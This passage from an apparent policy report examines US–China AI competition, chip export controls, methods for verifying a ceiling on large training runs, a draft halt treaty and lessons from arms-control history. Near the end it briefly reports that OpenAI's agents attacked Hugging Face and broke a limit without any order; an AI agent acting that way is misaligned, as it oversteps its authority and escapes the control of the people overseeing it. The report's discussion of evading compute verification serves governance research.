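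### Export controls as restraint on a rival

An export control is a limit one country places on another without its consent. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Strategic Stalemates*, note that controls in the AI rivalry now also cover capital and personnel, but advanced chips remain the main target.

The US has both tightened and loosened its controls on chip exports under Trump. Under the Biden administration's rules, officials were to refuse by default any application to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. Trump reversed this in December 2025, and the following month the Commerce Department began considering applications case by case, under strict conditions, according to Tech Policy Press' *Technology restrictions have become a central instrument of economic statecraft*.

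In November 2026 the administration tightened a different control. Chinese companies that could not import certain chips had been able to rent them in third countries. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips when the seller knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or several linked ones. An H100 rates about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, about 1% of the capacity at Horinger.

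Data centres already above that line have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though many American-owned buyers are exempt. On 23 November the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the smuggling allegations, and six other firms in South-East Asia.

China has begun to build its own controls. On 16 October 2026 it proposed to ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. In *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the ban would cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure. Models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading abilities, could need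 permission to be exported. The draft lists no specific models, but Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size.

The draft rules would apply when a company installs a restricted model abroad, but not when foreigners use it through an online programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They exempt technology already public through open-source releases, so they might delay some future open-weight releases. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes analysts who say that companies will still be able to export restricted technologies if they follow the rules. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* describes the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country.

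The Chinese commerce ministry justified the draft partly as a way of "ensuring that AI remains under human control", repeating Xi's phrase in support of a specific numerical limit. But the limit applies only to what a company may send abroad. A company could still train a model twice that size and use it freely at home, so the draft does nothing to prevent a loss of control inside China.

### Bargaining power or distrust?

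Controls create bargaining power if the other country wants them lifted and believes it can earn their removal. The requests Alvin Graylin heard in Shanghai show that the first condition is at least partly met. The second looks doubtful. Washington relaxed the H200 rule before Trump and Xi had reached any agreement on AI, and none of their published AI commitments since then mentions chips. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issues the controls, presents the remote-access rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from evading existing restrictions, and gives no terms for ending it.

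Rhodium Group's projections suggest that this power may not last. They compare the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms under two American policies. In the first, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through American cloud providers. In the second, it enforces strict controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences.

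| American policy | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated access | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls make a large difference in 2027. They matter much less by 2030 if China succeeds in making its own chips, because the American advantage would then be 5 times with strict controls and 3 times without them. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled course between the two policies is most likely.

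Critics say the controls encourage Chinese chipmaking. According to Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, the controls convinced Chinese officials and companies that they had to become self-sufficient, and protected Huawei from foreign competition. Jensen Huang, who resigned from Nvidia after the Megaspeed scandal broke, similarly argued for keeping China dependent on American chips, which would also mean selling more of them. Somala and Bye agree that Huawei will improve substantially by 2030 but think it is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia, because the controls restrict the equipment and components it most needs. The controls have probably made China more determined to produce its own advanced chips while making them harder to produce.

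American chip controls have affected trust less than either side's rhetoric suggests. The two governments agreed on the incident channel while the controls were in force. China published its own draft three weeks later, and the talks continued. The Treasury helped write the remote-access rule under Scott Bessent, who also leads the AI dialogue for the United States. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and Xi still asked for more coordination on AI safety that day.

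A warning line, however, does not reduce either country's capability, so this record is little evidence of whether chip controls would obstruct a ceiling. Beijing would accept a ceiling only if it believed that Washington wanted safety and was not simply trying to keep China behind, and each new chip rule makes that harder to believe. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a chip control lengthens the leader's lead, which gives it more room for caution, but probably also increases enmity, which reduces that room.

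The most promising use of the chip export controls would be to ease them in exchange for China accepting a ceiling on AI capability. A ceiling favours the United States unless China gets something in return, and China lacks licensed access to chips, which Washington can grant in stages. China could use the chips to run existing models for its factories and hospitals while a limit on training stayed in place, provided that someone could monitor how Chinese companies used them. American hawks would object that the same chips could train a frontier model if China broke the agreement. The offer will also become less attractive as Huawei's output grows, and Beijing is already trying to do without American chips.

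## Could each side check that the other was complying?

The United States and China could probably check each other's compliance with a limit on very large training runs using existing methods, if each let the other's inspectors into its data centres. A much lower limit would protect better against dangerous models, but neither country could be confident that the other was complying. Promises about how armed forces use AI are even harder to check.

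Large training runs are difficult to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from very few factories. To check compliance with a limit, each country would need to know how many advanced chips exist, where they are and what they are computing. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that the success of the whole effort depends on finding hidden chips. Otherwise, inspectors would see only the computing power each country chose to show them.

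### A large run and a small one

Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100. In a day it does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, so a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days. A developer with 1,000 chips could finish in 29 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is a hundred times larger, so finishing it in the same time takes 100,000 chips.

The table compares how visible these two runs would be. The power figures are based on *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), and the chip prices are based on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The rest comes from Koopmanschap and Barten.

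| | 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days | 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Power | About 1.3 megawatts | About 130 megawatts |
| Cooling equipment | Air-cooled units like those on a hospital or supermarket | Large cooling plant that stands out from the air |
| Data centres worldwide that use as much power | Between about 1,300 and 30,000 | Far fewer than 1,300 |
| Cost of the chips at 2025 prices | About $31 million | About $3.1 billion |
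| Share of the world's roughly one million untraced chips | 0.1% | 10% |

Satellites find the large run much more easily. A site with 10,000 chips draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers, yet its building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Few commercial buildings that small have cooling towers, so the site looks odd from above, unlike a site with 1,000 chips. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every site below. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt limit depends on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

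Electricity records also help, but many factories draw steady power too, and a government could generate its own. Some naval reactors produce more than the 130 megawatts the large run needs.

Chip purchases are the best clue to the small run, but not every chip can be traced to its owner. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. A buyer could acquire a thousand of these without changing anyone's estimate.

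A cheat can also use fewer chips for longer. The 10²⁶ run takes about 290 days with 10,000 chips and nearly eight years with 1,000. A government breaking a 10²⁶ ceiling from a site too small for satellites to find reliably would therefore have to keep the run secret for more than nine months. Breaking a 10²⁴ ceiling would take only a month, even from a much smaller site. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a state working hard at concealment might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the top of that range would be difficult. Some people have suggested putting data centres under the sea, but *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a frontier model.

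### How inspectors would check

Much of the later work on checking AI agreements builds on Shavit's 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Shavit asked how one government could confirm, without learning another's secrets, that the other had not trained a forbidden model. His design combined a register of chips, activity logs on each chip, and inspectors who would compare the logs with the owner's account of how the chips were used.

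Baker, Kulp and colleagues extended this to six largely independent layers of checking in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), drawing on interviews with 18 experts. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, so a side that cheated would have to get past all six. The table groups the main methods slightly differently and relies mostly on their judgement of which methods are ready.

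| Method | What it detects | Secrets it could expose | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registration | Chips that never reach a declared site | Who owns computing power, and where military clusters are | Largely, for new chips |
| Data centre inspections | Extra chips, missing chips and tampering at known sites | Layout, equipment and security | Yes, once governments allow them |
| Devices in or beside chips | Training disguised as permitted work | Possibly the model, its data and its code | No, though some sensors work in the laboratory |
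| Recomputing samples of training | False accounts of a declared run | Data, code and weights | No |
| Intelligence gathering | Hidden sites and secret purchases | The watching country's own sources | Yes |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whatever insiders know | Unrelated secrets, if questions range too widely | Yes, but nobody knows how well they would work |

Registration works because the industry has so few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory they use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could record each chip's serial number at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. Officials could first test such checks on the smaller problem of enforcing export controls, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends. The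 paper rates video inspection of data centres as relatively established. Armed forces may be reluctant to contribute to a complete register because the other country could use it to choose bombing targets.

In Shavit's scheme, inspectors examine a random sample of chips rather than every one. They check serial numbers, look for tampering and read the logs. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within a month of its end. For a run slightly above 10²⁶ FLOP, they would have to examine about 60 chips a year. For a run of 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to examine about 3,000 a year, because a smaller run leaves evidence on fewer chips.

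Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch for training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP across a world stock of 10 million chips, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. The stock is now about twice as large, so roughly twice as many inspectors would be needed, which is still affordable. Owners who didn't want foreign inspectors in their buildings could send sampled chips to a neutral site. Governments' unwillingness to admit inspectors is a bigger obstacle than the cost.

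A visit shows that a chip is where it should be but not what it did last week. Shavit proposed having the chip record this itself. At random moments, its built-in software would save whatever part of the model was in its memory, along with a hash, a short code calculated from that part. The owner couldn't later substitute a different model, because its hash wouldn't match.

Both countries would struggle to trust the chip. China would worry that an American designer had left a backdoor in it, and the United States would worry that Chinese engineers had altered it after delivery. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms strong enough to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. As of November 2025, they had seen little progress since that estimate.

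Separate devices avoid some of this problem because both countries can examine them, and inspectors can fit some of them to existing chips. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clipped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current during permitted work. A program that learned only from those recordings flagged at least 99.9% of the periods containing forbidden training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours.

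That is impressive for a sensor with no access to the model or its data. But Kimpson tested only one chip and a small model, and found that the monitor can fail undetected if the operator has corrupted the original recordings. Inspectors would therefore need to control how those recordings are made. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording a fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a cluster. Neither method can find an undeclared data centre.

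Recomputation tests whether the owner's account of a training run is true. The owner keeps a transcript with the training data, the settings and copies of the model saved at several stages. Inspectors start from one saved copy, repeat a short stretch of training and check whether the result matches the next copy. They repeat only a short stretch because repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original. Even if the transcript is accurate, the hardware may make the results differ slightly. Researchers still have to work out how much difference to tolerate and how to recognise a transcript written to deceive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such proofs of training as needing more research.

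Recomputation also requires access to a company's most valuable secrets, such as training data, which OpenAI is very unlikely to give Chinese officials. Baker and colleagues suggest running the calculation on small computing clusters that both countries can physically guard, so that inspectors learn only whether the company's account matched. This fits the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's aim of letting each country see that the other is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), the initiative's main report, identified workable approaches. It did so under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, according to IAPS, a think tank whose researchers contributed to the report.

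Only intelligence agencies and insiders can reveal a site that no one has declared. The two countries already spy on each other and need no treaty to do so, but an agency that learns of a secret cluster from a source inside it may refuse to show its evidence. A Chinese engineer who reported a military project to foreigners could expect a long prison sentence or worse, and an American who reported one to Beijing would risk prosecution for espionage. Still, a large project involves many people, including builders and electricians, and its leaders could never be sure that all of them would stay silent.

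These methods could support a ceiling of around 10²⁶ FLOP fairly soon. Inspectors would watch the large data centres, which both governments probably know about already, and spies would look for others. A 10²⁴ ceiling would be much less secure. Baker and colleagues studied only runs that use thousands of chips for several months, and the small run in the worked example falls below that scale.

### A draft treaty

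The report by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, contains a full draft treaty in 15 articles. Earlier proposals include *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The institute's draft is unusually detailed about enforcement, so it shows clearly what a serious halt would require.

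The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs free of oversight. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty would forbid repeating that run. Other draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set their bans at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous.

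Governments would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it into a monitored site. At the speed in the worked example, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft assumes faster, less precise arithmetic, which cuts this to two years. According to the draft, clusters of 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and clusters of 10,000 probably would be too. It describes detection as uncertain at 1,000 chips and difficult below 100. The registration rule would therefore cover clusters that other countries could rarely find on their own.

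The United States and China would run the system as the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only when all its members agreed. A technical body would track chips, approve training methods and pass everything it learned to both countries. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve any training run above 10²² FLOP in writing before it began. The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train. Inspectors would check compliance with the ban partly by interviewing scientists, which may be practical because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

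A country that suspected a breach would ask for an explanation, and the accused country would have five days to give one. The council could order an inspection with 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in any one country. If it found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the offender give up chips, or call for sanctions. Countries could also take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment.

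The council's consensus rule is a serious weakness because it would let China block an inspection of a suspected Chinese site, and the United States do the same at home. The accused country could apparently also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. A refusal would look suspicious, but the council could do nothing about it. The other country could still impose sanctions, ban visas or appeal to the UN Security Council, and under the draft it would be expected to try such steps before any Protective Action, except in an emergency. But Protective Actions need no prior vote. A government with credible evidence that its rival was close to superintelligence might well decide that it faced an emergency and go straight to sabotage or bombing, a frightening prospect between two nuclear powers. It would be safer to let either country demand inspections without the other's consent, and the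 limit of 20 a year would prevent much of any harassment that followed.

A country could also break the limit before others had time to respond. If a government expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 chips, those chips could reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, long before any deadline for an explanation. One such run might do little harm, because the drafters set the limit below the level they consider dangerous. The same site would need 29 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which leaves more time to respond but not much to negotiate. Destroying the world's AI chips would give far more warning, since a country that cheated would have to rebuild an industry, but people would lose the benefits of today's models. Scher and colleagues judged monitoring the chips to be a better compromise.

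To people who fear a surveillance state, they answer that a company or government with sole control of superintelligence would have much more power over everyone else. They accept that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argue that better algorithms would otherwise defeat any limit on chips. They admit that under the treaty the United States would lose its lead, give up useful technology and risk leaking secrets, and that governments were not yet worried enough to sign.

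The research ban is the least convincing part. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that violators might work in small secret data centres even when inspectors know about the large ones. A few scientists using ordinary computers would be even harder to find. US courts might also strike down a law against publishing mathematics. A treaty that limited only large training runs would be easier to pass and to check, but it would lose its effect as algorithms improved.

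### Why checking gets harder

The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The 100,000-chip run in the worked example would become the 1,000-chip run, and satellites would no longer be much use. Dario Amodei and others say that AI research sped up sharply in 2026, so the change may come sooner. Negotiators could lower the ceiling to keep pace, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller sites.

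A developer can also spread training over many places. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, found that this could get around the draft treaty's limit on unregistered clusters, and recommends stricter registration, chip tracking and protection for whistleblowers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that cloud companies will struggle to notice a training run split among several of them unless they share information about suspicious customers.

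Open-weight models leave inspectors with even less to watch. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft's 10²⁴ limit and had published the weights of many of them. The draft forbids large amounts of further training on these models but accepts that nobody can stop people from using them. In August 2025 its drafters thought that running existing models would do little to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That judgement is much weaker now that AI writes most of the code at leading companies. If a country can use permitted models to invent better training methods, inspectors must also check what those models are being used for, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one.

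China's chip industry could make the register harder to keep complete. Huawei still produces far less computing power than Nvidia, but inspectors would need access to each new Chinese factory. The draft would halt production wherever inspectors could not track it, which Beijing might see as an attack on its independence. Smuggling has already left gaps in the records. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and one million H100s had reached China illegally by late 2025. To count them, Beijing would have to admit that its companies had them, so an agreement would probably need an amnesty.

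Even without new algorithms, a pause can become less stable over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower who agree to stop while their stocks of computing power keep growing. A secret project would need less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, so the other country would have less time to respond. In one example, cooperation remains worthwhile for both countries only until about month 19. The date depends on the numbers chosen, but the mechanism is plausible and is a good reason to limit chip production during a long pause. The institute's draft allows for such a limit.

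### Why the military pledge is different

To check a ceiling, inspectors need things they can count and measure. After the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a pledge to involve humans in military decisions that use AI, but that pledge gives inspectors almost nothing to count or measure. A drone that waits for an officer's approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the need for approval overnight. The model inside the drone may be small enough to run on a single chip.

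*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also contrasts AI agreements with nuclear ones, which depend on physical measurements that experts can compare with an objective standard. AI has no equivalent test that would reveal a harmful outcome in advance. Even an inspector with complete records might see that an officer pressed a button but not know whether the officer understood the decision or had time to refuse.

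Armies are unlikely to hand over those records anyway, because they would show how an army finds targets, how quickly it reacts and who may order an attack. Inspectors could check that a military data centre was obeying a training ceiling by measuring its power use from outside a locked room, but to check a command system they would have to learn how it works. The Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds that detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI face severe political challenges in sensitive areas such as weapons.

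The two armed forces could still explain their rules for approving attacks, or let observers watch an exercise. That might expose a misunderstanding, but it would not show what either would do in a war, when waiting for a human to approve an attack could mean losing a ship. Compliance would depend mainly on how much each government wanted to keep control of its weapons. Both want that control in peacetime, and each would find it hardest to tell whether the other still did during a war.

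## What does their arms-control record suggest?

The United States and China have both joined treaties on things they could do without, such as chemical weapons and certain refrigerant gases, and have mostly kept to them. They have never agreed to limit a weapon that either thought might decide a war between them. The United States accepted such limits with the Soviet Union, but it later left two of those treaties and let the last one expire in February 2026.

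### What Washington agreed with Moscow

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Within four years the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and lived for years beside one missile factory in each country. The Soviet factory also made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one, so American inspectors scanned containers leaving the factory.

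The United States and the Soviet Union both feared that inspectors under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty would learn about other weapons. They therefore agreed to end the inspections after 13 years and rely on their own intelligence. *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe's study of arms control across 24 military technologies, describes this compromise. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and Trump withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. He also complained that China, which had never signed it, was free to build such missiles.

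The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, so that neither country could strike first and hope to block the retaliation. George W. Bush left it in 2002 without accusing Russia of cheating. He said it hindered the United States from developing defences against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks" (quoted in Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Trump left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Beijing would have to expect that a later president might abandon an AI agreement even if China was complying with it.

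New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, stopped working before it expired. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Vladimir Putin offered to respect the treaty's main limits for another year while the two countries negotiated, but Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The administration gave up the limits on Russia because they did not cover China. The day before the treaty expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that true arms control was "impossible" without China (Kimball, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, 2026).

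### Why China stays out of nuclear talks

China has long argued that its nuclear arsenal is too far behind the American and Russian ones to belong in the same talks, according to The Irish Times' *Of nuclear arms and men* (2026). China had about 250 warheads in 2015 and has about 600 now, and the Pentagon expects it to have 1,000 by 2030, according to *What comes after New START?* from CISAC, a Stanford research centre. The American stockpile is roughly 3,700. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, complained in February that China's arsenal has "no limits, no transparency, no declarations and no controls", Fortune reported.

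China has tended to reject arms-control limits that would keep it in an inferior position and to accept them once it has what it needs. It denounced the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and exploded its first bomb a year later. It stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for 24 years, then joined in 1992 as one of the five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers. In 1996 it signed a complete test ban two months after finishing its own tests. If it treats AI the same way, it will want to catch up before accepting limits.

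Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In a four-point declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no limits and did not mention AI. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it negotiates. But Trump told Fox News the same morning that when asked to stop building, the Chinese ask him to give up 2,000 weapons, so they probably still make the demand in private. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no basis yet for formal disarmament talks between the three, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

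### Treaties that include both countries

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but provides no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret programme, Biopreparat, from 1973 to 1991. More than 50,000 people worked there, and they prepared some of their anthrax and smallpox for delivery by long-range missile. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that Western governments learned the scale of Biopreparat only after one senior scientist defected in 1989 and another in 1992. It is therefore reasonable to hope that somebody will expose a large secret AI project, but that might take 16 years, as long as Biopreparat ran before the first defection.

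The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. China joined the convention in 1984. The State Department has since questioned China's compliance, and without inspections neither country can settle the matter. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for checking compliance. Its ambassador argued that a country could still hide work at undeclared sites, and American officials also worried that checks would expose companies' secrets. Both objections would also apply to AI inspections.

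The Chemical Weapons Convention is the better model. The United States and China both ratified it in April 1997, and international inspectors visit private chemical plants in both countries. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another at about 12 hours' notice, and the treaty's executive council can stop one only by a three-quarters vote. The draft AI treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has no such rule.

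Even so, no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, and a 1998 American law lets the president refuse one on national security grounds. The United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons in 2023, 11 years late. Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined, and Russia protected it at the UN Security Council.

Both countries signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and China has never ratified it. Even so, each country believed for years that the other had stopped testing, the United States in 1992 and China in 1996. In February 2026 DiNanno accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had used "decoupling", which weakens the seismic waves that reveal a test. China's ambassador did not directly address the charge but rejected "false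 narratives" about a Chinese nuclear threat, according to ThePrint. The treaty provides for inspections that might settle the dispute, but they can't begin until the United States, China and other countries ratify it.

The two countries have cooperated most successfully on limiting industrial gases. The 1987 Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer, and the Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended it to hydrofluorocarbons, which are refrigerants that warm the climate. China ratified the amendment in 2021 and the United States in 2022. American chemical companies wanted it because they sold the replacements, and Trump had already signed a law in 2020 that required similar cuts. The amendment also gave China until 2029 to make its first cut, while rich countries began cutting in 2019.

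Compliance with the older ozone rules has been imperfect. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, were rising, and a year later they traced about half of the increase to eastern China. Chinese officials raided factories, and emissions fell sharply. Foreigners had detected this breach by local producers by measuring emissions from outside China, a method that cannot detect a secret AI training run.

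### Four conditions

These agreements suggest four conditions that make limits easier to accept and keep. The table shows how far each agreement met them.

| Agreement | Rough parity? | Could others check? | Cheap to give up? | Shared fright? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes, because both kept other nuclear missiles | Yes, the war scares of the early 1980s | Both destroyed their missiles, and the treaty collapsed in 2019 |
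| Biological Weapons Convention | Mattered little | No | Yes for the United States, but Soviet leaders disagreed | Partly | The Soviet Union cheated |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Mattered little | Yes | Yes | Yes, gas attacks in the Iran–Iraq war | Both ratified it |
| Test ban | No: the United States had held more than 1,000 tests and China 45 | Yes, except for small tests | Partly | Yes, radioactive fallout | Both signed, but neither ratified |
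| Kigali Amendment | No, but China got more time | Mostly | Yes | Yes, the ozone hole and climate change | Both ratified it |
| A ceiling on frontier AI | Nearly in models, but not in chips | Yes for very large training runs | No | Not yet | None so far |

Limits are easier to agree on when countries are roughly equal, because none of them is then held in second place. China's best models are only months behind America's, but an equal limit would still seem unequal to Beijing because China is short of chips. Extra time might help, since China accepted the common rules of the Kigali Amendment when it had longer to meet them. Unequal terms can also cause resentment. In a 1922 naval treaty, Japan accepted three tonnes of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States could each have, and in 1934 it announced that it would leave the treaty.

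Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic about verification. They ask whether outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and whether inspections would expose secrets beyond the weapon itself. When the uses look alike and the technology is widespread, inspections must be intrusive, but governments can't tolerate them because they would expose too much else. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and found almost no agreements in it. Anti-satellite weapons are an example. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a ban on them, and that inspections could reveal too much about other American space systems.

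Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. That is probably right for the military pledge that Bessent described, but less convincing for a ceiling on very large training runs. Inspectors could check large data centres for such runs, much as governments let them check nuclear plants. But inspectors could learn much more from a data centre, because it may serve banks, hospitals and an army, while a nuclear plant has few uses.

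Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess. Péczeli (2024) similarly thinks arms control can manage competition in emerging technologies but not limit their development. Rules on use would suit hacking or autonomous weapons, but would be a poor defence against loss of control because, as Vaynman and Volpe concede, governments could respond only after the damage was done.

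Frontier AI fails the third condition most clearly. Arms control works best for weapons "that are not especially valuable", according to *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023). Governments have banned chemical weapons but not nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible, because armies can manage without chemical weapons. Both Trump and Xi want AI for growth as well as for war. The two countries are therefore more likely to ban narrow uses of AI than to limit frontier AI itself, as they did when they promised in 2024 to keep AI from deciding on nuclear attacks. The INF Treaty offers some hope for a ceiling on frontier AI, since the US and the Soviet Union gave up valuable missiles while keeping others that could reach many of the same targets. A ceiling that left today's models in use would require a similar sacrifice.

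The fourth condition, a fright, has often mattered more than years of argument. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led to a hotline and a partial test ban within a year, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years after scientists reported the ozone hole. The break-in at Hugging Face frightened many people in the AI industry, but Trump called their warnings a hoax two months later. Each government still fears the other's AI at least as much as its own. A fright that led Washington to blame Beijing would probably speed up the race.

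### Where the comparison fails

Unlike missiles, AI is a commercial product. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with earlier arms control on eight dimensions, argues that economic competition would keep driving AI forward even if governments settled their military rivalry. The Chemical Weapons Convention also regulates a commercial industry, but it required companies to give up little that they wanted to sell. A ceiling on frontier AI would limit the main product of companies such as OpenAI and Moonshot.

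Washington and Moscow could also order their own armed forces to destroy missiles, but private companies build most frontier AI. Each government would first have to bind those companies, which can lobby and sue in the United States at least. Because AI is a general-purpose technology, a treaty can't simply ban it. Lamberth and Scharre compare banning all AI to nineteenth-century governments declaring "No industrialization."

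The speed of AI progress is another problem. New START kept the same warhead limits for 15 years, whereas a ceiling on compute would need frequent changes as algorithms improved. In an example from Gan's model of a pause, verified safety research by both countries extends cooperation from about 19 months to about 25, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to nearly 32 months. Even the longest of these periods is much shorter than the 30 years the ABM Treaty lasted.

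An AI agreement would also need a test for when the danger had passed, so that it could end. None of the eight treaty regimes that Finke examined has one. He proposes a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. He would let a country leave with four months' notice, so that members could respond if an outsider began catching up. Four months is roughly the shortest time in which a company has built a frontier data centre. Beijing might reasonably object, since the United States left the ABM Treaty, which required a longer notice period of six months.

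Accidental violations may be harder to prevent with AI than with missiles, because an AI agent could break a limit without any order, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. An accident can end mutual restraint. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany refrained from bombing each other's cities, but this ended after German aircraft hit central London by mistake in August 1940 and Britain bombed Berlin in reply. The incident channel could help the other government tell an accidental violation by an AI agent from cheating.

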